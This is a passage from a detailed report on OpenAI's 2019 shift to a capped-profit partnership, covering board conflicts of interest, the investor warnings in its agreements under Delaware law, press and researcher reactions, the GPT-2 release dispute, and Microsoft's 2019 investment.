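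The directors had no obvious source of legal or administrative help that did not depend on the business. Companies in a group often share officers, and the arrangement does not mean that either man gave bad advice. The ban on voting also did not clearly stop a director with a stake from arguing for a decision or preparing the papers for it, and Brockman could have chaired a meeting about a payout even if he was barred from voting on it.

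Limited time also constrained the board's oversight. In the 2020 return, OpenAI listed Hoffman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo and McCauley at three hours a week each and Zilis at ten, for a total of 22 hours, or about half of one full-time job. It listed Brockman, Sutskever and Altman at 10 hours each for the charity and 30 for related organisations. The directors who worked for the company therefore knew the most about it.

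The IRS had treated this kind of dependence as a warning sign in the 1998 ruling. The second hospital lost its exemption partly because its representatives would get most of their information from executives with ties to the investor. OpenAI's executives had no such ties to an outside investor, but they or their colleagues could have their own interests in the partnership. The charity also reported in 2020 that it had no written whistleblower policy. Such a policy might have given employees a safer way to tell the directors something that managers had not.

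Helen Toner, who joined the board later, left after it dismissed Altman in November 2023. In a statement quoted by the advocacy group Public Citizen, she said the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz similarly thought that the directors who removed Altman seemed worried that they were increasingly unable to supervise him. The 2023 board was different from the one in 2019, but it relied on the same basic arrangement.

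### Who could enforce the rules

It was first up to the directors to enforce the conflict-of-interest rules against one another. A limited partner might have been able to sue over a breach of the partnership agreement, but had little reason to object to a vote that paid limited partners too much. The public, which stood to lose from such a vote, had no contract with OpenAI to enforce.

That left government to enforce the rules. The IRS could tax an insider's excess benefit or withdraw the charity's exemption, though withdrawal would have punished the charity for the conduct of its insiders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more suitable powers, but their leverage over the company came largely through the board, and they would lose much of it if the board gave up control. Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the 2025 open letter, listed the commitment to a majority-independent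 board among the safeguards at risk from OpenAI's later restructuring, but it put most weight on keeping a legally enforceable duty to advance the mission.

An attorney general had to learn of a problem before acting on it. OpenAI had to file annual financial reports with California's charity registry, but most of its activity was now in OpenAI LP, whose tax returns were not public. If a director with an undisclosed indirect interest voted on a matter, the charity's accounts would not necessarily show it. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz also warned that regulators' depleted budgets would make it hard for them to intervene effectively.

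In California, private people can sometimes sue on the public's behalf, but only if the Attorney General grants them "relator" status. Musk and Zilis, by then a former director, applied for it. The Attorney General rejected their application in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). His office instead dealt with OpenAI directly, and that October the two sides signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on the restructuring.

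## What the partnership agreement warned investors

Before investors put money in, OpenAI needed them to accept that the board might give up profit for the mission, since they were the ones who would complain if it did. State attorneys general could act in the opposite case, if the board put profit ahead of the mission. OpenAI wrote the terms for investors into the agreements that they and employees signed, and put a summary on the first page.

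### Which wording dates from 2019

OpenAI included part of this summary in its March 2019 announcement, as a picture of a purple box. It wrote in the caption that its paperwork for investors and employees started with "big purple boxes like this".

The fuller text that people usually quote comes from the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, a company that did not exist in 2019. In court papers answering Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) said the company was formed on 28 December 2022.

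The term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018 is closer in time. *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, a list of trial documents, quotes the warning at the top of the term sheet. Its lines about risk and donations match OpenAI Global's almost word for word, apart from the company's name. But a term sheet is only a proposal, and investors may have signed something different.

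A fourth version is on the first page of the operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a related company whose members included OpenAI employees. The table compares the opening warnings.

| Clause | Term sheet, August 2018 | OpenAI LP, March 2019 | OpenAI Global, December 2022 or later | Aestas, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk; investors could lose their capital | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
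| "In the spirit of a donation"; uncertain role of money after AGI | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May never make a profit; may reinvest all its cash | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |

Only the warning that the mission comes first was certainly in the partnership agreement in 2019. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that everyone had agreed to this, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The charity's 2020 tax return, which an officer signed under penalty of perjury, also lists the mission's priority among the agreement's required terms.

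The evidence for the clauses on profit and reinvestment is nearly as good. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's Attorney General, quotes the clauses and says investors "were clearly notified" of them. It cites the 2019 announcement and a later web page.

It is less certain that OpenAI LP's agreement included the lines about risk and donations. It probably did, since OpenAI used them before and after 2019, but OpenAI left them off the first page of the Aestas agreement. Altman did tell Musk on 6 March 2019 that all the investors were clear "they should never expect a profit", in an email quoted in Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*.

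### What each clause allowed

The warnings that the investment was high-risk and that investors could lose their capital changed the least, because a limited partner can always lose the whole sum invested, as Ben and Carla could in the bakery. The warnings gave OpenAI a defence if an investor later complained of not knowing the risk, but they would not have protected it if it had lied about a particular fact, such as how much cash the partnership had.

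OpenAI then advised investors that it "would be wise" to view the money "in the spirit of a donation". This advice did not turn an investment into a gift, and investors gave up very little by accepting it. A donor who gave $10 million to OpenAI Nonprofit could claim a tax deduction but would get no return, while an investor who put the same amount into OpenAI LP in the first round got no deduction but could receive up to $1 billion.

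In the same sentence, OpenAI warned investors that they might not be able to predict what role money would play once AGI existed. It did not explain further. AGI might make most goods so cheap that wealthy people could buy little that others could not, or governments might distribute the gains in some new way. Either would be a problem for investors in OpenAI LP. OpenAI hoped to work out how to pay them a return only after it had built AGI, so the payments could arrive when their value was hardest to predict.

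The line can also be read as a boast, because an investor who took the warning seriously had to believe that OpenAI might change the world economy, which was also the best reason to invest. Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who cites estimates by the economist Anton Korinek that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. On Korinek's assumptions, OpenAI itself would be worth $30.9 trillion. Lovely concedes that it is tempting to dismiss such numbers as fantasy, but points out that OpenAI encouraged the fantasy with lines like this one.

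Under the partnership agreement, the duty to the mission and the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". For example, if OpenAI LP had a model ready to sell and the board held it back for a year of safety tests, losing $500 million in sales, investors could not complain that the board should have put the sales first. The clause applied only when the mission and profit conflicted, and the board was in the best position to judge whether they did.

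OpenAI also warned that the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could reinvest "any or all" of its cash flow in research and related expenses. If OpenAI LP had $300 million to spare every year for ten years, it could spend all $3 billion on computers and researchers and pay investors nothing, because their caps set a maximum return but no minimum.

Boards of ordinary companies can also reinvest profits, but they must do so for the shareholders' benefit. In 1919 Michigan's highest court ordered the Ford Motor Company to pay a dividend of about $19 million, after Henry Ford made clear that he wanted to spread the benefits of the business among workers and customers. OpenAI's clause was well suited to preventing such a lawsuit. It did not require OpenAI to reinvest, and the board could still pay investors as soon as it could afford to.

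### How Delaware law gave the terms their force

The terms could bind the people running OpenAI LP as well as warn investors, because Delaware law lets a partnership agreement restrict or remove fiduciary duties. The law allows the same in a limited liability company's agreement, so OpenAI could repeat the terms when it later set up OpenAI Global and Aestas as limited liability companies.

The agreement cannot remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. This narrow rule bars a party from using its powers under a contract arbitrarily or in bad faith in a way that denies the other party what both had plainly agreed on. It does not require the board to look after investors' interests.

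In the 2018 term sheet, OpenAI proposed that the directors' fiduciary duties would "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners". This sentence had more legal effect than any of the wording about donations. The directors already owed a duty to the charity, which no agreement with investors could cancel. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1991 that the people who control a charitable foundation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals. Once the duty to the limited partners was gone, the directors no longer had to reconcile it with their duty to the charity.

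OpenAI's wording was slightly different in the announcement, which called advancing the Charter's aims the partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation". The difference could matter in court because a primary obligation leaves room for a secondary one. An investor might still have been able to sue over a decision unrelated to the mission, such as selling computers to a director's friend at half their value. If the duties ran "exclusively" to the nonprofit, the investor would have to find a breach of contract instead. Delaware courts expect clear language before they accept that a contract has removed a fiduciary duty, and a summary on the first page would not settle the question alone. The later versions referred readers to Section 6.4 of the agreement, but the operating agreement was still not public in May 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025).

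The first page of the Aestas agreement has ordinary securities notices directly below the mission paragraph. They warn that no regulator has approved the interests, that OpenAI has not registered them for public sale, and that holders may not freely resell them. The mission paragraph goes further than these descriptions of the asset, because it concerns what the people running the company owe the buyer.

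OpenAI's more recent warnings to investors are more conventional. In a document for prospective investors, it listed its dependence on Microsoft for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" as a risk, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks* (2026). Such a warning helps a company if an investor later claims that it hid the problem, but it doesn't change the directors' duties.

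### Who could sue if OpenAI neglected the mission

Few investors would have wanted to sue if OpenAI LP had neglected the mission in order to make more money. A charitable investor such as Reid Hoffman's foundation might have had a reason to object, but it would have needed to show that the agreement not only allowed the board to forgo profit but also created a duty the foundation could enforce.

Employees were better placed to notice neglect, and some had joined because of the mission, but they also had more to lose. Under the Aestas agreement, a member who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company and its other members, or all of that member's units were cancelled, including those already earned. A researcher who resigned in protest would have had to give up either the right to sue Aestas over past events or what might be most of their wealth. The release had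 exceptions, such as one for payments that the company had wrongly withheld through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but none for neglect of the mission.

Altman signed the agreement in three places: for OpenAI GP as manager, for the members listed in an attached schedule, and for existing members. He could sign for both groups of members because OpenAI GP held a power of attorney from them. An employee could therefore become subject to a new version without personally signing it. Such powers are common in investment partnerships, and their use here does not mean that the members objected. The agreement dates from 2023, so it cannot prove that OpenAI's staff had accepted similar terms in 2019.

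The partnership agreement did not cover donors. Musk sued over his gifts to the charity, rather than under the agreement. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed his claims after the 2026 trial.

That left the attorneys general, whose power over the business depended on the charity's board. Not For Private Gain pointed out that this power also depended on the agreement, in which the company had changed its fiduciary duties to match the charity's. Without the board's control, the commitment to put the mission first would have been a promise between OpenAI and its investors, neither of whom had much reason to enforce it.

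### A merger that pays investors nothing

The announcement gave an example of how far the mission could override investors' interests. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors", to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. This went further than the Charter, which promised that OpenAI would stop competing with such a project and assist it, but did not mention a merger or the effect on investors.

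Suppose that in late 2019 a rival laboratory with a better safety record is about a year from building AGI. The OpenAI directors who have no financial stake in the company vote to join it. OpenAI LP gives the rival its models and computers for free, and its researchers go to work there. The limited partners, who have committed about $1.18 billion, receive nothing. The table lists complaints they might make and the terms that apply to each.

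| Investor's complaint | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| I have lost everything I put in. | The agreement warned that investors could lose their capital. |
| The directors should have got the best price. | Their duties ran to the nonprofit, not to the limited partners. |
| The company was about to become profitable. | It had no obligation to make a profit. |
| My money has made a competitor rich. | The mission came before profit, and the Charter promised help to such a competitor. |

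The second answer would matter most. When directors sell an ordinary Delaware corporation for cash, courts expect them to seek the best price they reasonably can for shareholders, and giving the company away would be almost impossible to defend. Under OpenAI's terms, the directors would need to show that they honestly believed the merger served the mission. The reinvestment clause would not help much, because it covers spending cash on research, not transferring the whole business.

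The answers would be weaker if the rival paid. Suppose it gave OpenAI LP $2 billion in cash for a business worth $5 billion. The mission's priority could justify the low price, but it would not obviously let the nonprofit keep all the money. If OpenAI LP then closed, the agreed payout rules would apply to the $2 billion, and the partners could collect up to their limits. Investors could sue for their share under the contract, even if they had waived fiduciary duties owed to them.

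The nonprofit would also lose money in a merger without payment. OpenAI told California's Attorney General in 2025 that the nonprofit had received a capped stake in the company for the assets it transferred in 2019, in addition to its right to everything above the caps. It would have to write off both the stake and that right, which makes it easier to believe that a board that voted for such a merger was sincere.

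The warning does not mention another obstacle. Under Delaware law, limited partners who hold more than half of the limited partners' interest in profits must consent to a merger, unless the partnership agreement provides otherwise. Microsoft had supplied 85 percent of the limited partners' contributions, so it might have been able to block the deal. OpenAI could remove this vote in the partnership agreement, or avoid a formal merger by licensing its technology to the rival and letting its staff leave. A board that wanted to keep its promise would have had to settle this before Microsoft invested.

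Investors could also argue that the directors acted in bad faith. They might have a case under the implied covenant if the rival belonged to a friend of the directors and its safety record was no better than OpenAI's. A court would be much less willing to decide which of two honest laboratories was safer, and the Charter contains no test for comparing them.

### Sacrifice or legal protection

OpenAI presents the warning as proof that it put profit second. The legal terms give this some support, because a company that wanted only to avoid complaints about risk could have used a standard notice without changing its directors' duties. OpenAI asked investors to give up remedies that shareholders normally rely on, and the merger example shows how much they could lose as a result.

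Musk's adviser Jared Birchall read the same terms in 2018 and saw an ordinary for-profit company. He testified that he had thought "a for-profit asking for donations wasn't realistic", according to Courthouse News. On this sceptical view, the warning mainly protected OpenAI from investors who wanted more profit, and could not protect the public if OpenAI's own managers wanted the same. Almost every clause gave the company permission to do something, and only the priority of the mission suggested a duty. The people with the best legal standing to enforce that duty would gain if OpenAI ignored it.

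The warning also reassured people who were not investing. Altman mentioned it to Musk as evidence that the new company was consistent with OpenAI's purpose. Musk testified that he had read the prominent line about donations in the term sheet but not the fine print, which included the terms under which investors could profit. The line was a caution to investors about losing money, but a donor could easily take it to mean that nobody was investing for profit.

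Nobody has shown that the warning drove any investor away in 2019. Khosla Ventures, Hoffman's foundation and Microsoft all accepted OpenAI's terms. The investors who declined are harder to count. OpenAI had reportedly sought $500 million and raised about $176 million from partners other than Microsoft, but the warning may not explain the shortfall, because a laboratory with no product would have had trouble raising $500 million on any terms.

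Later rounds, when OpenAI had a successful business to sell, provide better evidence. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI told California's Attorney General that many potential investors had recently declined to invest because it could not offer them conventional equity. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on near-term changes to the structure. OpenAI was arguing for a restructuring at the time, so it had a reason to stress the problem, and investors may have disliked the profit cap more than the priority of the mission. Even so, investors who thought the 2019 terms were a formality would have had little reason to demand that OpenAI replace them.

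## How the change was received in March 2019

Few people outside OpenAI and its investors had read the partnership agreement in March 2019, so most people judged the new company by the announcement and by what they already thought of OpenAI. The best account of the argument from that week is an essay that Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher at Google, wrote the day after the announcement. He wrote that reactions ranged from "yeah makes sense" to "wow WTF this is bullshit", and that his own was roughly "ehhhhhhhhh, okay". He showed the essay to few people at the time because "lots of people were yelling", and published it in 2020 with some edits.

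### Press coverage and online discussion

VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence* summarised the announcement on the day and quoted no critics. TechCrunch also summarised it but expressed doubts. Three days later, Tech Brew's *OpenAI, You've Changed* (2019) joked that OpenAI had learned it needed "investors, not just donors". The most hostile article was Vice's *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit*. Ruth McCambridge, writing for the charity sector in Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), based her article on a Financial Times report and ended with Kurt Vonnegut's line "So it goes."

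Some of these writers got the structure wrong. TechCrunch called OpenAI a "former nonprofit", and McCambridge wrote that it would "cease being a nonprofit", although the nonprofit still existed and controlled the new company. Tech Brew described OpenAI as turning the nonprofit into "a smaller division", which reverses the legal relationship but fairly describes where the staff went. OpenAI added to the confusion by announcing that "OpenAI" would from then on mean OpenAI LP. TechCrunch could not tell which of the two organisations Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, worked for. Irpan did not understand why the policy team belonged to the company while "policy initiatives" belonged to the nonprofit.

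The articles give little indication of how many people objected. TechCrunch wrote that the 100-times cap had "rubbed some the wrong way", without naming anyone or estimating how many. None of the five articles quotes a donor, an investor or an expert on charity law.

Online discussion is not a much better measure. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* lists the points that users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, gave to stories about OpenAI in 2019.

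| Story | Date | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The language model GPT-2 | 14 February | 426 |
| OpenAI LP | 11 March | 269 |
| MuseNet, a music generator | 25 April | 814 |
| Microsoft's $1 billion investment | 22 July | 1,119 |

The creation of the company drew about a third as many points as the music generator, and less than a quarter as many as Microsoft's investment. Points measure interest rather than approval. On LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about the dangers of advanced AI, a post called *[Link] OpenAI LP* drew no comments, though members discussed the change elsewhere on the site.

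Current and former OpenAI employees wrote about the change on Twitter. Irpan gathered from their posts that there had been a lot of internal discussion, and everyone he saw was voicing "cautious support", though he warned of "obvious sampling biases". Employees who disliked the plan had good reasons not to say so in public, and Irpan's decision to hold back his essay suggests that people with moderate views also kept quiet.

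### The founding promise

The most common complaint was that OpenAI had broken its word. In 2015 the founders had written that they would pursue their goal "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which TechCrunch wrote "doesn't leave a lot of room for interpretation". The next sentence of the 2015 post strengthens the complaint, because in it the founders explained that since their research was "free from financial obligations", they could "better focus on a positive human impact". They had offered independence from investors as a reason to trust OpenAI, and were now giving up that independence while still asking to be trusted.

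OpenAI answered that its circumstances had changed. It wrote in the announcement that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned when starting OpenAI". Clark told TechCrunch that the change had not surprised insiders, because OpenAI had spent more than a year discussing it with everyone involved.

TechCrunch also suggested, half seriously, that a profitable company is in a sense free from financial obligations. A better version of this defence is that OpenAI LP had no obligation to earn its investors a profit, because they had agreed that it might never make one. But it still had to keep attracting new investors, which is a financial constraint even if it isn't a contractual one.

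Anyone could see the change on the day by comparing the 2015 and 2019 texts. Clark's statement was much harder to check, and its accuracy depends on who counted as "involved". Court records released years later show that Musk and some large donors knew of the plans, though this does not necessarily mean they agreed to them. The records contain much less about smaller donors. The founders had addressed their promise to the public, which heard nothing of the plans until the announcement.

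Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had never believed the promise, so he didn't feel betrayed. He told Kahn in July that people who thought Musk and Altman had founded a nonprofit for the good of mankind "were fooling themselves", and called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

### Becoming like its rivals

The founders of OpenAI had presented the organization as an alternative to laboratories owned by large companies. TechCrunch asked how a company that would now make decisions "very much informed" by the need for a return differed from "the megacorps". Irpan summarized the critics' case as being that it was good for nonprofit AI laboratories to exist, "and now there is one fewer". This objection applies even if no one at OpenAI is greedy or dishonest. If every leading laboratory has investors, none is well placed to publish a valuable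 result or abandon a dangerous product when doing so would lose its investors money.

In reply, Clark told TechCrunch that Sutskever and Brockman would lead research and technology, "with Sam helping out on other aspects of management". He said they had all worked together for some time, so it "isn't much of a shift internally". This understated the role of Altman, who was chief executive and had just given up the presidency of Y Combinator. Clark's reply also did not address the objection, which was that the same people might behave differently once they had investors.

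Brockman gave a more direct answer in an interview that spring, arguing that the important question was who would benefit from AGI, not whether a nonprofit or a for-profit built it. Ordinary companies owe duties to their shareholders that rule out some decisions, he said, whereas OpenAI LP owed its duty to the Charter and could always choose what was right for the mission. His account of the legal terms was largely accurate, but it left out the pressure on a company that will soon need more money.

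Irpan doubted that profit was as corrupting as critics feared. He pointed out that the machine-learning laboratories of the largest technology companies all had groups working on the social effects of AI, and he saw no reason why such groups could not also work on threats to human survival: "You can't make money if you're dead." In later edits, he conceded that coordination between laboratories gets much harder once profits are involved. This was a large concession, because OpenAI had said it feared a race in which nobody had time for safety.

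Nobody could test this criticism in March 2019, because the company had hardly begun to operate under its new terms. The first evidence came in July with the Microsoft deal. Brockman then told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a technology, and would refuse if licensing conflicted with the mission. By February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao had described OpenAI as "obsessed with maintaining secrecy" (TNW, 2020).

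### Whether more changes would follow

Irpan also described the fear that the new structure would not last. OpenAI had just turned from a nonprofit into a capped-profit company, and he asked what would stop it from moving further and how anyone could know that the cap of 100 times would not become 1,000 times. He wondered whether the minority of directors with stakes in the company might use their wealth to take over the board's decisions. He also worried that OpenAI's culture, which "grows organically and bleeds organically", might change gradually in a way no rule could prevent.

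The argument that this change would lead to another had some basis. OpenAI had changed its structure because it needed money, it expected to need much more, and each new investor could ask for better terms. OpenAI had also written that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

OpenAI could point to its expectation that later investors would get lower multiples, and to its voting rule for conflicts of interest. But it had not promised lower multiples, and the announcement did not prohibit changes to the rules.

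A supporter on LessWrong later argued the opposite, that creating OpenAI LP had made OpenAI much less likely to become an ordinary for-profit company. There had been some risk of that while it was a nonprofit short of money. The founders' private talks in 2017, which the supporter could not have known about, strengthen this argument, because the founders nearly set up a public benefit corporation with no profit cap.

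Later events justified Irpan's general worry, though his example was wrong in its details. The multiples for new investors fell at first. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a LessWrong post, notes that Altman put the cap in "single digits" in 2021. The same post cites reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. If that applied to a cap of 100 times, it would reach Irpan's 1,000 times in about thirteen years. In October 2025 OpenAI went further and turned the business into a public benefit corporation.

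### Profits from a charity's work

McCambridge pointed out that some members of the nonprofit's board could have a financial interest in the company it governed, and suggested that "maybe we should call this 'partial inurement'". Inurement is the passing of a charity's earnings to insiders, and tax law forbids any amount of it. The serious objection behind the joke is that if it was wrong for directors to profit from the charity's work, it would still be wrong when only a minority of them did.

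Donors had paid for three years of research and for the reputation that attracted OpenAI's staff. Some of the people who decided to move most of this into a company could own part of that company. Even if they sincerely believed the move served humanity, they might have been the wrong people to judge it because of that possible stake.

"Partial inurement" goes too far as a legal charge, because a deal that benefits insiders can be lawful if the charity gets a fair price. McCambridge could not have discussed the price, because OpenAI had not published one.

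Vice focused on the investors instead, writing that OpenAI now existed "in part to enrich venture capitalist investors". Its main support was a list of the founders' and early donors' business interests, such as Peter Thiel's investment in the data-mining company Palantir. The list shows that rich investors had helped start OpenAI, but it is weak evidence about who would profit from OpenAI LP. It includes Musk, who had no financial interest in the company, and there is no sign that Thiel was one of its first investors.

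TechCrunch was more impressed by the voting rule, which meant that "theoretically the keys to the safe" were with people who had no reason to rob it. Brockman defended the change that spring by saying that if OpenAI succeeded, investors and employees would get roughly what they might get from a fairly successful start-up, a small fraction of the value OpenAI created. Altman made a similar argument in 2020, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. He thought a successful OpenAI might capture nearly all the future value in the universe, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

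Sutskever later defended the investors' claim on profits as temporary. At Stanford eCorner in 2023, he admitted that the audience might find the plan to become a nonprofit again "totally crazy", but he thought it could happen around the time very capable computers were causing great economic disruption.

In March 2019 readers could see the directors' names, the voting rule and the first investors' cap, but not which directors held stakes, how large those stakes were, or what OpenAI LP had paid for the nonprofit's technology. Brockman's comparison with a fairly successful start-up looks less accurate now. In 2026 he testified that his own stake was worth almost $30 billion, though by then OpenAI had given up the profit caps.

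### AGI as a way to attract money

OpenAI justified the high cap by saying it expected AGI to create enormous value. TechCrunch thought it was a matter of opinion whether these were "the words of confidence workers, or merely confident ones". Vice, which was more critical, reported that experts considered AGI a "conceptual myth" based on false or unprovable assumptions about intelligence, and expected hype about AI to serve OpenAI's financial interests. It also cited a survey by MMC, a London investment firm, which found that 40 percent of European start-ups classified as AI companies did not use AI.

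The survey has little bearing on OpenAI, which did work on real AI, as Vice admitted. A better argument for the critics is that investors had to spend their money before anyone could test the promise of AGI. A company that predicts unlimited value can make any cap look small and attribute any delay to the difficulty of the task.

Other critics accepted OpenAI's goal but not its account of how to reach it. According to Changelog's *OpenAI creates a "capped-profit" to help build artificial general intelligence*, they complained that the announcement treated money as the only barrier to AGI, or implied that OpenAI would develop it "in a vacuum", without the rest of the field. The first complaint is unfair to the announcement, in which OpenAI wrote that computing power mattered "in addition to algorithmic innovations". It fits Sutskever's Reddit comment of the same day a little better, since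 he discussed only computing power. But he was arguing that OpenAI needed more of it to stay at the cutting edge, not that it needed nothing else.

Irpan thought OpenAI's defenders often misunderstood the critics. The defenders wrote blog posts explaining the case for preparing for AGI, as if the critics had failed to follow it. In his view, the critics understood the argument but thought OpenAI did not believe it and was using it as a front for "their true goal of staying financially solvent".

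Nobody outside OpenAI could settle in 2019 whether AGI was only a pretext, but emails published since then count against that idea. They show that the founders were already discussing in private in 2017 how much hardware AGI would need and who should control it. Brockman's notes from the same year show that he also wanted to become very rich, which is compatible with believing in the technology.

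Vice also said that OpenAI had made no "paradigm-shifting breakthroughs", and cited a robot hand and the Dota 2 program as examples of its work. It did not mention GPT-2, the month-old language model whose successors made OpenAI famous.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI had announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue almost any opening passage in fluent English. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and abusive messages, so it released only a small version at first. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the largest in November.

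Many researchers disliked this. According to Irpan, they often granted that OpenAI did good research but accused it of exaggerating the importance of its results and provoking the press to get attention. When OpenAI announced a company for investors less than four weeks later, these critics thought it had sought the attention to raise money. Irpan wrote that they saw OpenAI LP as one more case of "burning research goodwill to funnel money into GPUs". He felt that the attacks on the company were largely an extension of those over GPT-2.

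The press coverage also reflected the earlier dispute. TechCrunch opened by saying that OpenAI "may not be quite so open going forward", and described its research as "occasionally withheld in order to save the world". McCambridge described a tool that researchers at MIT and IBM had built to detect machine-written text, which made OpenAI's work, which was meant to benefit humanity, look like a problem for other people to solve.

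Brockman defended OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 that spring. He said the decision could have gone either way, and that when nobody can tell whether releasing a model will do good, the default should be caution. He also saw it as practice for later models that would clearly be too dangerous to release.

Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for OpenAI LP in August 2018, almost six months before GPT-2 appeared, so the simplest version of the critics' theory, that OpenAI invented the company to exploit GPT-2's publicity, is wrong. OpenAI may still have welcomed the publicity while it was looking for investors.

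The new company created a lasting difficulty for OpenAI's claims about safety. A nonprofit with nothing to sell has no obvious commercial reason to withhold a model, but a company with investors may do so to protect either the public or a valuable asset, and outsiders can't tell which from its behaviour. TechCrunch wrote that readers would now be "much more justified in attributing a profit motive" to OpenAI's work.

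### How soon AGI might arrive

Irpan thought the argument about the company was really a disagreement about AGI. The people who accepted the change were mostly those who gave AGI a serious chance of arriving soon, by which he meant something like "at least 5%". To them, OpenAI needed billions of dollars to have any influence over the most important technology in history, and the cap and the board's control were sensible attempts to limit the damage. People who put the chance near zero saw an organisation with no product asking for billions to build something imaginary. Tech Brew told readers who feared AGI to relax, because experts thought it was "decades away at best".

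Each side then doubted the other's honesty. Irpan called this the typical mind fallacy, the assumption that other people think as you do. People who found near-term AGI absurd could not believe that OpenAI was sincere, while people who found it plausible could not believe that anyone sincerely ruled it out for the next fifty years. Irpan had some sympathy with the people who doubted OpenAI, because longtime researchers had probably seen many companies mislead investors about what they could do, and OpenAI did not look very different from outside.

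He also thought OpenAI's beliefs would tend to reinforce themselves, because a laboratory founded to build AGI attracts people who expect it soon and puts off people who don't. The laboratory then makes decisions based on shorter forecasts, which attract more of the same people. If he was right, agreement among OpenAI's staff was weak evidence that the new company was necessary.

Irpan's explanation fits the disputes over money and hype better than those over the broken promise or the directors' stakes. Someone could expect AGI within ten years and still think a charity should keep its promises. Early AGI could even be a reason to oppose the company. On LessWrong, people who took AGI seriously disagreed about the change. The supporter who thought OpenAI LP had averted something worse agreed with a questioner that adding economic incentives was dangerous by default, but considered the safeguards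 basically adequate. This supporter valued the board's control, and the fact that investors did not choose its members, more than the profit cap.

Irpan doubted that AGI would come soon. He first put the chance at 10 percent by 2045, but had moved the date to 2035 by the time he published the essay. He accepted the company because he thought either outcome would be tolerable. If AGI came soon, OpenAI would need the money, and he trusted a laboratory that already had a safety team. If it did not, some venture capitalists would lose money on a risk they understood, and the world would get some interesting research.

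He did not consider what would happen if OpenAI built a very profitable business long before it built AGI. Investors would then have large returns to protect and good reason to press for more, while the nonprofit might not yet have received any returns above the caps.

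## Microsoft's investment and the first year of the new company

In March 2019 OpenAI had a company that could accept investors, OpenAI LP, but it had raised less money than it wanted. On 22 July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, about nineteen times what the nonprofit had spent in 2018. Most of OpenAI LP's capital now came from Microsoft, which had its own products to sell.

### Why Microsoft agreed

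Court documents described by GeekWire show that in 2016 Altman negotiated what he called a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft, and OpenAI moved its research from Amazon's cloud to Microsoft's Azure. A year later OpenAI asked Microsoft for far more machines for its Dota 2 project. Microsoft turned it down, with one executive calling the cost "a non-starter", and OpenAI took the work to Google.

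Microsoft changed its mind because of Google's progress. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he compared how the two companies trained their models. That month Scott and Amy Hood, the finance chief, asked Microsoft's board for the $1 billion. According to GeekWire, they wrote in their memo that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results. Scott also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what to build. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to do the work itself.

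Microsoft wanted a demanding customer and access to a strong research team. These reasons for investing had little to do with OpenAI's mission and would also have applied to an ordinary company.

### What each side received

Microsoft (2019) announced that it and OpenAI would build supercomputers together, that OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and that Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercialising new technologies. OpenAI (2019) added that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider.

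| | OpenAI's side | Microsoft's side |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1 billion, with a possible second billion | An interest in OpenAI LP, with returns of up to $20 billion |
| Cloud computing | Supercomputers designed for its research | OpenAI's spending on cloud computing |
| Commercial rights | Licence income without building its own product | Preferred position in selling technology short of AGI |

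OpenAI could refuse to license a technology despite Microsoft's "preferred" status. In a filing quoted by Heath, Musk's lawyers say the 2019 licence covered only one model.

According to the same filing, Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion, but Microsoft then halved the sum, hoping that a smaller investment would "press OpenAI to commercialize". The lawyers had an interest in presenting Microsoft's motives this way. But GeekWire separately reports that Microsoft had an option to invest a second $1 billion, which would have let it wait for results before investing the rest.

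At Microsoft's request, OpenAI also agreed to leave Microsoft's return limit, 20 times its investment, out of the announcement. When Kahn asked about the limit that week, OpenAI would not disclose it. The public therefore knew the limit for the first, much smaller round, but not the one that applied to most of the money.

### How much was cash

Neither company announced how much of the $1 billion was cash and how much was cloud credit. Kahn called it a cash investment, some of which might return to Microsoft as cloud purchases. Nadella told the New York Times that much of the money would come back to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*. Blockport's *Nadella* reports that Nadella testified in 2026 that the agreement began with about $1 billion in cloud services. That conflicts with Kahn's account, and GeekWire's report of the same testimony does not mention it.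 Kahn's description is the better evidence because he was reporting at the time and had put questions to OpenAI, but it does not establish how or when Microsoft paid.

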